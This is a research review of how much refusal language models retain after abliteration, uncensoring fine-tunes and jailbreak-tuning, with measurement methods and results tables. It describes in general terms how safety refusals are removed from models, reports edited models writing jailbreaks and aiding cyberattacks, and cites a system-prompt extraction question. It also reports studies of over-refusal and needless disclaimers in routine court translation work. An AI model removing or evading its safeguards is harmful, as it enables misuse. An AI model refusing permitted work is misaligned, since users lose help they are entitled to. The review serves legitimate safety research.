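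Some change just before the answer is expected, since every training example affects how the model starts its reply. The researchers therefore also used a probe that distinguished long requests from short ones, a difference unrelated to harm. This probe's gap also shrank, to 58% in versions with weakened refusal and 72% in the others, but it tracked refusal much less closely. The harm signal therefore seems to be specifically connected to refusal, though the study doesn't show that its decline caused the extra compliance. The location and timing of the pattern both fit the shallow alignment account.

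The near-perfect separation is partly due to the choice of test requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. On these requests, versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the gap at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The signal can still be decoded after fine-tuning, but it is weaker. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

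### Learning to answer what it once refused

It remains unclear why some harmless datasets weaken refusal and others don't. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify one way this can happen. They trained models to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. This training can also make the models more willing to answer harmful requests that were not in the data.

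This happened only if the model originally refused many of the training requests and had no easy way to recognise them. In two versions of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% and 91% of the training requests. After training, it failed to refuse 5% of harmful test requests in the first version and 69% in the second. The requests in the first dataset, unlike those in the second, shared an obvious surface feature, so the model could learn to ignore that feature without becoming more compliant in general. Wang and colleagues ran each version once and counted refusals by their wording, so the size of the difference is more informative than the exact percentages.

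The result is relevant to developers who want to reduce over-refusal, since they also train models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Including refusals of similar harmful requests in the training data, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, might limit the spread of compliance to harmful requests. This spread is less likely to explain all of Cao and colleagues' results, because chat models already answer most ordinary instructions like those in Alpaca. Shallow alignment may help explain the rest, since each of their runs trained on 1,600 answers that start immediately, which could make models less likely to open with a refusal. But GSM8K's answers also start immediately, and training on them left refusal intact in most models.

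### Why a fall in refusal is harder to attribute

Abliteration targets only refusal, whereas fine-tuning also teaches the model the style, opinions and facts in the example answers. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares both methods of removing refusal on two models. Training on harmful answers changed the models' abilities and internal states more than abliteration did.

In one of the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the models to adopt an obedient persona. The share of replies that received the highest harmfulness score rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama 2. The test requests addressed the models by the persona's name, so the result might reflect a general loss of refusal, a role the models had learned to play, or both.

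Hartford's method allows a cleaner comparison than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals. He also deleted answers he considered biased, so a difference between his model and WizardLM could come from either change. Isolating the effect would require training two copies of a model on datasets that differ only in whether they include refusals, with several random seeds for each.

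Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, but they left it out of their main results because they could not attribute a change in its compliance to refusal alone. Before fine-tuning, the model completed its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning and completed it in at most 50 of 676 replies to test requests of all kinds. The judge therefore evaluated the conclusion of a chain of reasoning before fine-tuning and mostly a direct answer afterwards.

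## What refusal capacity means and how it is measured

A model's capacity to refuse can mean four different things:

- how often it refuses harmful requests
- whether it still recognises that a request is harmful
- whether an instruction can make it refuse
- how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones

Tests of modified models mostly measure how often the models refuse. A model can still recognize harm after abliteration, but checking this requires other tests, such as asking it whether a request is dangerous. Researchers also usually run ordinary refusal tests with a single neutral system prompt, so the tests don't show whether a model will refuse when told to, as an abliterated model still might.

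A published refusal rate describes a model together with its system prompt, because in unedited models the prompt can change the rate a great deal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models requests for help with protein design and tested five of those models with four other system prompts. Refusal rates varied with the prompt by at most 7 percentage points in the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in the other three.

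To measure how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, a test needs both kinds. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of harmful requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}.$$

J is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones scores 0.35, lower than the 0.48 of a model that refuses 50% and 2%. In *RefusalBench*, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, although six models refused more often. The test's riskiest requests concerned toxins and dangerous pathogens but had a legitimate research purpose, so J in this test measures how strongly a model responds to risk, not whether it was right to refuse.

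### Six results from the same 100 replies

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. A modified model's retained refusal is its refusal rate on harmful requests. Conditional retention is the share of requests refused by the original model that the modified model still refuses. It helps compare modified models whose originals refused at different rates. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests.

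Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful content. It can include hedged compliance, in which the model warns the user or begins to refuse but then supplies what the user asked for. Some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. These include deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request without declining it, and garbled output, which is empty, repetitive or unreadable.

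Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. Someone edits it and sends the same requests to the edited copy, which replies as follows.

| Reply from the edited model | Number |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal, with a stock phrase | 20 |
| Deflection, without a stock phrase | 10 |
| Hedged compliance, with a stock phrase | 15 |
| Plain answer with harmful content | 40 |
| Plain answer too vague or wrong to be harmful | 10 |
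| Garbled output | 5 |

If the original also refused the 20 requests that the copy refuses outright, these replies give at least six results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, outright refusals only | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Conditional retention, outright refusals only | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Refusal rate, including deflections | 20 + 10 | 30% |
| Refusal rate, by stock phrases | 20 + 15 | 35% |
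| Replies without harmful content | 20 + 10 + 10 + 5 | 45% |
| Harmful compliance | 15 + 40 | 55% |

Someone advertising the edited model could correctly report that it refuses only 20% of harmful requests, and the original developer could correctly reply that it withholds harmful content 45% of the time.

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% overstates how often a model complies with harmful requests. In the main part of Young's 2026 study, a separate classifier found harmful content in 75.1% of edited models' non-refusing replies. Garbled output does not explain most of the other 24.9%, since it made up at most 0.6% of the replies from any original or main edited model.

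### Partial answers and disclaimers

Much of the variation between published refusal rates comes from whether partial answers are counted as refusals. Across all the models in *RefusalBench*, 30.2% of replies were direct or indirect refusals. Adding off-topic, truncated and empty replies raises the figure to 31.5%, and adding answers that left out something substantial raises it to 47.3%.

Researchers have made opposite choices about how to classify partial replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but omits the harmful specifics. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a yes-or-no rule that counts partial fulfilment as compliance. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if two judges both marked it as complete.

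People find partial answers hard to classify too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Li and colleagues defined their own categories of full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and their two annotators, working independently, agreed on all 100 replies they sorted. Precise definitions may have helped, or the replies may have been easier to classify.

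A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether a model adds warnings to its answers. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to translate and summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings, many of them about sexual offences. This is routine work for court staff, so any refusal was an over-refusal. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 0.2% of the translation requests but added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations.

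The researchers then abliterated Llama 3.3 70B. Its refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, but its disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. Measuring only refusals would miss the warnings that a clerk would still have had to delete to get a faithful translation.

Chance also affects the results. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a disclaimer to random sampling. One reply is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a particular request, although some of this noise averages out over many requests.

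### Keyword matching and automatic judges

Keyword matching, which searches replies for stock phrases, is fast and needs little compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *Beyond a Single Direction* compared two automatic methods against hand labels for 50 replies to harmful requests. Keyword matching found only 36% of the refusals, though it never labelled an answer as a refusal. A safety classifier found 84% of the refusals but mislabelled 12% of the answers as refusals.

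Where a phrase appears in the reply also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) hand-checked 67 replies that a keyword filter had flagged and found that 63 were refusals. All 54 that opened with a stock phrase were refusals, while the four errors were substantive answers with the phrase somewhere in the middle.

Language models that label replies, known as automatic judges, tend to agree with human labels more often than keyword matching does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a judge called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for keyword matching. But judges can also overcount refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50 replies. The panel labeled the other five as refusals, while most annotators did not.

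A model's own labels are an unreliable measure of whether it refused. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that two small models labelled nearly all of their own replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a stronger judge marked as answers.

### Cohen's kappa

Two methods can agree often just by chance. If two judges each call 5 of 100 replies refusals but never choose the same ones, they still agree on the 90 replies that neither calls a refusal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that simple agreement can therefore greatly overstate how consistent judges are.

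Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each method assigned its labels at random, at its usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two judges who never chose the same refusals score about −0.05.

In the earlier example, keyword matching finds 35 refusals, and a judge that counts deflections as refusals finds 30. The totals are close, but the two methods disagree on 25 replies: the 10 deflections and the 15 hedged answers. Observed agreement is 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.56, so kappa is 0.19 / 0.44, or about 0.43.

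Kappa can be very low despite few disagreements when nearly all replies get the same label, because the agreement expected by chance is already high.

### Agreement on edited models

Young used two methods to detect refusals in replies to harmful requests: a list of 33 stock phrases and the WildGuard classifier. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited models in the main part of the study. They disagreed on about 8% of the original models' replies and 28% of the edited models'. Lopsided labels can't explain the lower kappa for the edited models, because the original models' labels were more lopsided, with each method classifying about four-fifths of those replies as refusals.

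In Young's tests, keyword matching over full replies gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. Long answers often contained a warning or disclaimer near the end, which matched the keyword list even though WildGuard had labelled the reply as compliance. The difference was larger for eight abliterated models that other people had published, where keyword matching gave a refusal rate of 22.9% and WildGuard 6.4%. Young had expected keyword matching to miss refusals in edited models, because an abliteration tool that searches for edits with few keyword matches could favour edits that change only the wording.

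When Young applied the list only to the first 100 tokens, as the abliteration tool does during its search, the average difference almost disappeared. But individual models still differed by 7 points on average, some in one direction and some in the other. Keyword counts could therefore rank two edited models in the wrong order even if their average across a large group is about right.

WildGuard and a second model judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed much better on the edited models, with a kappa of 0.82. This makes WildGuard's labels more credible, but nobody checked either judge against human judgments on these replies, and two judges can make the same mistakes. WildGuard also comes from the same developer as the OLMo models it judged, and their training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard.

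Agnihotri and colleagues did compare other judges with people on edited models, though on a small scale. Two annotators labelled replies to ten requests from each of 20 systems, half of them abliterated, and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts for each system had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.75 for keyword matching and a negative correlation for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Keyword matching overcounted refusals because of disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers, which fits Young's explanation. But a correlation between totals doesn't show that a judge labelled individual replies correctly, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested neither WildGuard nor Qwen3Guard.

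Keyword matching is also less reliable when a model has been strongly altered. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared keyword matching with an independent judge while changing a model's activations by increasing amounts. The two methods agreed on 78% of replies overall but on only 50% at the strongest setting, where the model produced repetitive nonsense. Keyword matching counts such nonsense as non-refusal, so a badly damaged model can score as successfully uncensored.

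### Deflection after refusal is suppressed

Suppressing refusal can also make a model deflect instead of comply. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied how Gemma 2 9B responds to harmful requests and to questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", both of which it normally refuses or deflects. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most associated with each kind of request, then switched off the top 250 at one layer while the model ran. A judge classified the replies to 20 requests of each kind as formal refusals, deflections or neither.

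| Requests | Layer | Refusals, before and after | Deflections, before and after | Neither, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 20 → 14 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 5 |
| Harmful | 31 | 20 → 15 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| About the model | 20 | 13 → 8 | 7 → 10 | 0 → 2 |
| About the model | 31 | 13 → 10 | 7 → 8 | 0 → 2 |

For questions about the model, the intervention at layer 20 replaced refusals with deflections more often than with other replies. After the intervention, the judge still classed 18 of the 20 replies as refusals or deflections, and a separate compliance score barely changed. The refusal rate measured by a phrase-based classifier fell from 100% to 35%, which on its own would suggest that the model had mostly stopped resisting.

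Deflection was less common on harmful requests. It accounted for one of the six lost refusals at layer 20 and three of the five at layer 31, where the model often switched from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Keyword lists built around first-person refusals would miss many of these warnings.

There were only 20 requests of each kind, so one or two replies could change the pattern. Khindkar and Povarova also suppressed selected features at one layer of one model, without editing its weights. Abliteration usually changes many layers, so it might turn more of these deflections into answers.

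## How much refusal each category retains

Modified models usually refuse far less than their originals, but most still refuse sometimes. In published tests, abliterated models have refused from under 1% to about 90% of harmful requests. Uncensored fine-tunes and models with several alterations also vary widely. Refusal rates differ more within each category than the averages differ between categories, so a model's label is a poor guide to how often it refuses.

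### Twenty public models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, which a language model drafted and Sokhansanj revised. Sokhansanj avoided the standard benchmarks because people who modify models may have used them as training data. A reply counted as compliance if it did at least part of what the prompt asked. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. About 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so about 17% were refusals.

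An earlier preprint by Sokhansanj (2025) gave averages of 18.8% and 74.1%. Most of the change probably comes from using a different automatic judge. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand as complying or not, then compared several judges against those labels. The preprint's judge matched 89.0% of the labels, while GPT-5, which scored the replies for the journal version, matched 99.7%. The figures below for individual models come from the preprint, so they are probably somewhat low for the modified models.

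| What the model's name or description indicates | Models | Lowest compliance | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5 | 4% | 19% | 41% |
| Uncensored | 3 | 59% | 75% | 84% |
| Abliterated | 9 | 35% | 67% | 84% |
| Abliterated, and also fine-tuned or labelled uncensored | 6 | 57% | 78% | 96% |
| Modified, with neither label | 2 | 88% | 92% | 96% |

Abliteration appears to work better on average when combined with further training, but the groups are small and their ranges overlap. Model family, size, maker and method also vary together. Sokhansanj favoured the largest and most recent model in each family, which gives broad coverage but few matched comparisons.

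Qwen2.5 32B allows the best comparison. The original complied with 12% of the prompts, an abliterated version with 82%, and a version that was both abliterated and fine-tuned with 96%. The increase from 12% to 82% is far too large to be chance. The further increase to 96% is only about seven prompts, and the fine-tuned version also used lower-precision weights, so there is weaker evidence that the extra training increased compliance.

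The sample also included modified versions of two other models. Abliteration raised compliance from 4% to 67% in Qwen2.5 14B. An "uncensored" version of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model complied with 59% of the prompts, only 18 percentage points more than its original, which had the highest compliance of any unmodified model at 41%.

Model size was not a useful predictor of compliance. One 14-billion-parameter model complied with 88% of the prompts, while an abliterated and fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B complied with 57%. The two least compliant modified models, at 35% and 47%, were abliterated derivatives of Llama. One of the most compliant models, at 96%, was a merge, and one of its component models complied with 88%.

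Compliance also varied by subject. Modified models complied with more than 75% of prompts for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, while unmodified models almost always refused them. Compliance increased least for prompts asking for prejudiced content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who modify models care less about removing these refusals.

Nearly half of the prompts concerned matters that Chinese law regulates, including some political subjects. Unmodified models, even some from China, answered several of these fairly often. The averages therefore combine ordinary safety refusals with the political avoidance that Pan and Xu would call censorship.

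### Ten models edited under the same conditions

Public models differ in too many ways to show how much refusal a particular edit leaves, so Young made the edits for the 2026 study under common conditions. The study covers ten models in five pairs, each with an earlier and a later release from the same developer.

Each method had the same number of tries on each model and the same limit on how much it could change the first word of ordinary replies. A program kept the version with the fewest refusals on a set of development prompts. Young then gave each selected model 972 other harmful requests and used the WildGuard classifier to count refusals. Of these, 772 came from public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young compiled.

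The table gives the share of the 972 requests that each model refused. As described earlier, the adjusted method removes one direction but leaves in place the part that overlaps with harmless requests, and it preserves the sizes of the weight rows. The method that removes several directions is a version of Piras and colleagues' self-organising map method.

| Model | Before editing | Difference in means | Adjusted direction | Several directions | ARA |
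|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
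| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

Olmo 3.1 32B refused 84.1% of the requests before editing and 10.8% to 68.3% afterwards, depending on the method. A public abliterated version of the same model, made by someone else, refused 0.7%. All five edited models fit the definition of "abliterated", although the highest refusal rate among them is about a hundred times the lowest.

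The method that removed the most refusal varied by model. ARA removed nearly all refusal from Gemma 4 31B but left 40.4% in Qwen3.8 27B, where the adjusted direction removed more. On the two smallest models, Young also tried the method that aims to isolate the part of the refusal signal that later layers use. It left refusal rates of 52.6% and 73.8%, the highest of any method tried on those models.

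Refusal can be reduced further than these figures show. Young tested eight public abliterated versions of five of the models, and four of those versions refused less than any of the edits in the table. For Qwen3.8 27B, the lowest public rate was 1.4%, against 14.0% for the study's best edit. The public versions that refused less had changed ordinary replies more, though their average benchmark scores stayed within one percentage point of the originals'. The study's limit on changes to ordinary replies therefore explains some of the refusal that remained.

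A maker's own refusal count can also be too low. The maker of a public ARA version of Qwen3.8 27B reported no refusals on 100 prompts. When Young ran the same method twice with the same default settings, the resulting models refused 59 and 63 of the 100 prompts. Such counts can mislead partly because a program selects the edit for doing well on the same prompts. In Young's tests, the method with the fewest refusals on the development prompts was also the best on the other requests in only seven of 12 comparisons.

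### Newer models are not uniformly harder to edit

In each of the four pairs of larger models, at least one method left no more refusal in the later model than in the earlier one. If newer models were generally harder to edit, every method should have left more refusal in the later model.

ARA's developer claims that older methods often fail on new models while ARA does not, and the OLMo pair fits this claim best. The two original OLMo models refused almost equally often, but the three direction-based edits left an average of 36.9 percentage points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one. ARA left slightly less refusal in the newer model than in the older one. In the Mistral pair, the direction-based edits left an average of 1.2 points less refusal in the newer model, so there was no sign in those results that the newer model was harder to edit.

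Some of the apparent resistance predated the editing. The original Qwen3.8 27B refused 13.1 points more often than Qwen2.5 32B, and the newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more often than its predecessor. Conditional retention, which allows for this difference, was 43.4 points higher in the newer OLMo model after the direction-based edits. In the other pairs of larger models, the difference in conditional retention was between −6.6 and 6.0 points, and none of these smaller differences was clear once Young allowed for variation between runs.

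The choice of requests mattered most for Gemma. Direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2 on malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points less on the public test sets. Whether Gemma 4 appears harder to edit than Gemma 2 therefore depends on which requests are used.

One method can also fail on a model that other methods change easily. The ordinary difference-in-means edit left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90.1% of requests, no less than before. Refusals on the development prompts stayed at 98% or higher even in versions that changed ordinary replies up to 30 times as much as the limit allowed. ARA reduced refusals to 0.6%, so the failure of the difference-in-means edit does not show that Gemma 4's refusal is hard to remove.

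### Two runs of the same method

The program that searches for a good edit makes random choices, so two runs can produce models that refuse at different rates. Young repeated all ten searches on the two smallest models with a different random seed. Retained refusal changed every time, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. ARA left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one with the first seed, but the difference disappeared with the second.

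To estimate the variation of a single run, Young used

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{2n}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two runs in case $i$ and $n$ is the number of cases. The sum is divided by $2n$ rather than $n$ because each difference contains the variation of two runs. This gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one run, and therefore about 9.2 × √2 = 13 points for the difference between two.

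Young counted a gap between an older and a newer model as larger than this noise if it exceeded about 26 points, twice that amount. Five of the 16 comparisons between larger models passed this test. If one assumes instead that runs vary more when refusal is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, only the comparison for the adjusted edit of the OLMo models passed. The ten repeated searches were not enough to determine which assumption is better. Young also had to assume that the larger models vary as much as the small ones, since each of their searches ran only once.

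Most of the uncertainty about a method comes from variation between runs of the same edit, so a researcher needs to test several edited copies rather than more requests. With 972 requests, the choice of requests makes each refusal rate uncertain by only about three points either way. The variation between runs doesn't matter to someone who wants to know about one finished model, because that model's weights are fixed.

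### Weight editing and fine-tuning on the same models

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, applied both abliteration and fine-tuning to the same six models, a comparison that neither of the two studies above makes. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were related models that write out their reasoning before answering.

The fine-tuning method was jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests that contain jailbreak text. Of the training examples, 2% were harmful and the rest were harmless text completions. The weight edit was Arditi and colleagues' method, which removes a single direction. The table shows refusal rates on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

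| Model | Before | After jailbreak-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

Weight editing left less refusal than jailbreak-tuning in three of the six models and more in the other three. It reduced the refusal rate by an average of 74.4% in the ordinary models but only 29.3% in the reasoning models. Jailbreak-tuning reduced it by an average of 62.3% in the ordinary models and 45.3% in the reasoning models.

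Two of the reasoning models refused fairly little to begin with, so there was less refusal to remove. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B refused 81.2% of requests before the edit and still refused 70.6% after it. Part of what causes a reasoning model to refuse may arise only after it has written some of its reasoning. A direction taken from just before it starts to write could miss that part, though Halloran did not test this.

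### When lower refusal becomes usable help

A model that no longer refuses may still give poor answers. Halloran therefore tested whether the altered models had become better at harmful tasks. In one test, each altered model wrote jailbreak prompts to make a target model comply with 200 harmful goals, with up to 20 tries per goal. A third model scored the results. Halloran ran the test against two target models, which gave 12 comparisons for each method.

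Weight editing increased the success rate in all 12 cases. Jailbreak-tuning lowered it in six, four of them involving reasoning models. Results for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B show that refusal and capability don't always change together. Jailbreak-tuning cut the model's refusals by more than half, but its success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.5% to 49.5%. Weight editing removed few of its refusals, yet its success rate rose to 77.5%.

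A second test contained 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. An automatic judge decided whether each reply would help with the attack, so the test didn't measure whether any attack would have worked. Weight editing raised the share of helpful replies in all six models, but jailbreak-tuning lowered it in three.

Some of these increases are small because the original models already helped with most of the requests. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B gave useful replies to 98.1% of them, so weight editing could hardly raise that rate. The same unaltered model refused 98.4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, which shows that the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests can be a poor guide to the rate on another.

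Halloran concludes that weight editing is the more dangerous method, and the results for these models support that. The evidence about fine-tuning in general is weaker because Halloran used only one training recipe. Jailbreak-tuning damaged the models' general abilities more than weight editing did, but Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove almost all refusal from Llama 2 70B without lowering its scores on two general benchmarks. A different fine-tuning method might therefore leave a model compliant and capable.

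Further training after an edit can reinforce the edit or partly reverse it. After Halloran trained the edited models on ordinary instructions, their success at the jailbreak-writing test fell by an average of 37.5%. In Sokhansanj's sample, the abliterated and fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B complied more often than the version that was only abliterated. Readers therefore can't tell from a name that mentions both alterations which effect the training had.

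### Requests related to terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to prevent terrorist use of technology, ran a pilot benchmark on 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 replies to requests for help with terrorism. Each prompt was a single question, without a jailbreak or a follow-up after a refusal. Two of the models, both versions without their safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

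Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals and another 15% were hedged compliance. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the prompt gave research rather than harm as the reason for the request, with the technical content unchanged.

The two stripped models complied more often than most of the models in Sokhansanj's sample. But two models are very few and the two tests used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't establish that stripped models are especially likely to help with terrorism. The results show that a model can lose nearly all its refusals even in an area developers treat as dangerous.

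### Why some refusal survives

The simplest reason a model still refuses is that the edit was incomplete. A tool may skip some matrices, remove only part of the refusal direction, or stop at a limit meant to protect ordinary replies. The public versions of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3.8 27B show that a less restrained edit can remove much of the refusal that remained in Young's models.

An edit can also target a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Other researchers attribute the failure of difference in means on Gemma 3 to a few unusually large activation values that dominate the average. The same problem could explain why the method failed on Gemma 4, though Young did not test the cause. However, Gemma 2 also has unusually large values in the learned factors of its normalisation step, and the method still removed some of its refusal.

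Llama models show how much the details of an edit can matter. Halloran's edit removed a single direction from Llama 3.1 8B and reduced its refusal rate from 98.4% to 9.9%. Piras and colleagues found that removing one direction had little effect on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the two least compliant modified models in Sokhansanj's sample were derivatives of Llama. The models and tests differ, but Halloran's result makes it less likely that the Llama family as a whole resists the method.

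Architecture accounts for some of the remaining refusal, because normalisation in Gemma and OLMo models can put back part of the removed direction. When Young corrected the adjusted edit for this, the refusal rate fell from 40.4% to 20.5% in Gemma 4 31B, but only from 65.0% to 57.5% in Olmo 3.1 32B. Normalisation therefore caused a substantial part of the remaining refusal in Gemma 4 but only a small part in Olmo 3.1.

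The way a developer trains refusal may explain more of the result for Olmo 3.1. A study of a much smaller OLMo 2 model found that training it to begin its refusals in more varied ways spread the associated changes in its activations over more directions, and removing one direction then had less effect. The results for Olmo 3.1 are consistent with this, since removing several directions left less refusal than removing one, and ARA left the least. But the pattern could have another cause, because ARA also makes a more flexible change to the weights and Young did not measure how many directions Olmo 3.1 uses.

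Later layers of an abliterated model might also compensate for the edit by responding to other signs that a request is harmful and making a refusal more likely. Editing every layer would stop them from writing along the removed direction, but not from using a different one. There is no direct evidence that such compensation caused the refusals in Young's models.

Finally, an edit may fail to remove refusals on topics that its example requests did not cover, since those refusals may depend partly on different directions. This could explain why compliance increased least for prejudiced content in Sokhansanj's tests. The fine-tuned models in that sample would need a separate explanation, such as training data with few examples of the subject.

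The topics that a model still refuses after editing vary between models, however. Many of Young's edited models refused none of the malicious-code requests but still refused some of the others. But the direction-based edits left much more refusal of code requests in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2. A model can therefore have a low overall refusal rate because it refuses a few requests on every subject, or because it answers almost everything except one subject.

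Researchers could separate some of these causes by measuring an edited model's activations while it refuses. If the activations still point along the removed direction, the edit was incomplete or the architecture restored part of that direction. If they do not, the model must be refusing through another mechanism, such as a second direction or compensation by later layers. Young checked that the corrected edit had changed the weights as intended but did not make this measurement.

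## What else changes when refusal is removed

FailSpy intended an abliterated model to differ from its original only in its refusals. Scores on general knowledge tests barely change, but researchers have found larger changes in arithmetic and programming after some edits, and also in how well models resist popular misconceptions and how optimistic their judgements are.

### General abilities

In the 2025 comparison, Young ran abliteration tools on 16 chat models, but for most of them recorded little more than whether each tool worked. Only three models have test scores from both before and after the edit. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), and GSM8K (math word problems). No edit changed an MMLU or HellaSwag score by more than 1.6 percentage points, but the GSM8K scores varied more.

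| Model | Original | Tool that searches for a good edit | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Young concluded that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to abliteration, and suggested that it may share circuits with refusal. Yi's loss of 18.8 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the other two tools edited the same model without measurable harm, so the loss came from one particular edit and was avoidable. Word problems may also magnify slight damage, since a mistake in one step spoils the final answer. The single-pass tools were not necessarily better, because Young reported refusal rates only for the searching tool and the others may have removed less refusal.

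In the larger 2026 study, Young gave 42 edited models five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and a change of one or two points on a single test could be due to chance. A few losses on individual tests were much larger, such as the 13.2 points OLMo 2 32B lost on a programming test after ARA. The version of the edit that corrects for normalisation did the most damage. After that edit, Gemma 4 31B scored 53 points lower on one programming test and 21 points lower on average.

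That badly damaged model had stayed within the study's limit on how much an edit could change the first word of ordinary replies. Across all the modified models, the first-word change had almost no correlation with the change in test scores (−0.03), while a measure that covered whole replies had a stronger one (−0.48). Abliteration tools commonly use the first-word measure to show that an edit does little damage, but a model can start an answer normally and go wrong later.

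Removing one direction from the residual stream does not necessarily harm a model much. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters after removing either the refusal direction or a random one. No model's score changed by more than about two points in either case.

One welcome side effect is a drop in over-refusal. In Young's 2026 study, refusals of 350 harmless prompts fell clearly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the Gemma 4 edit that had also failed to reduce refusal of harmful requests.

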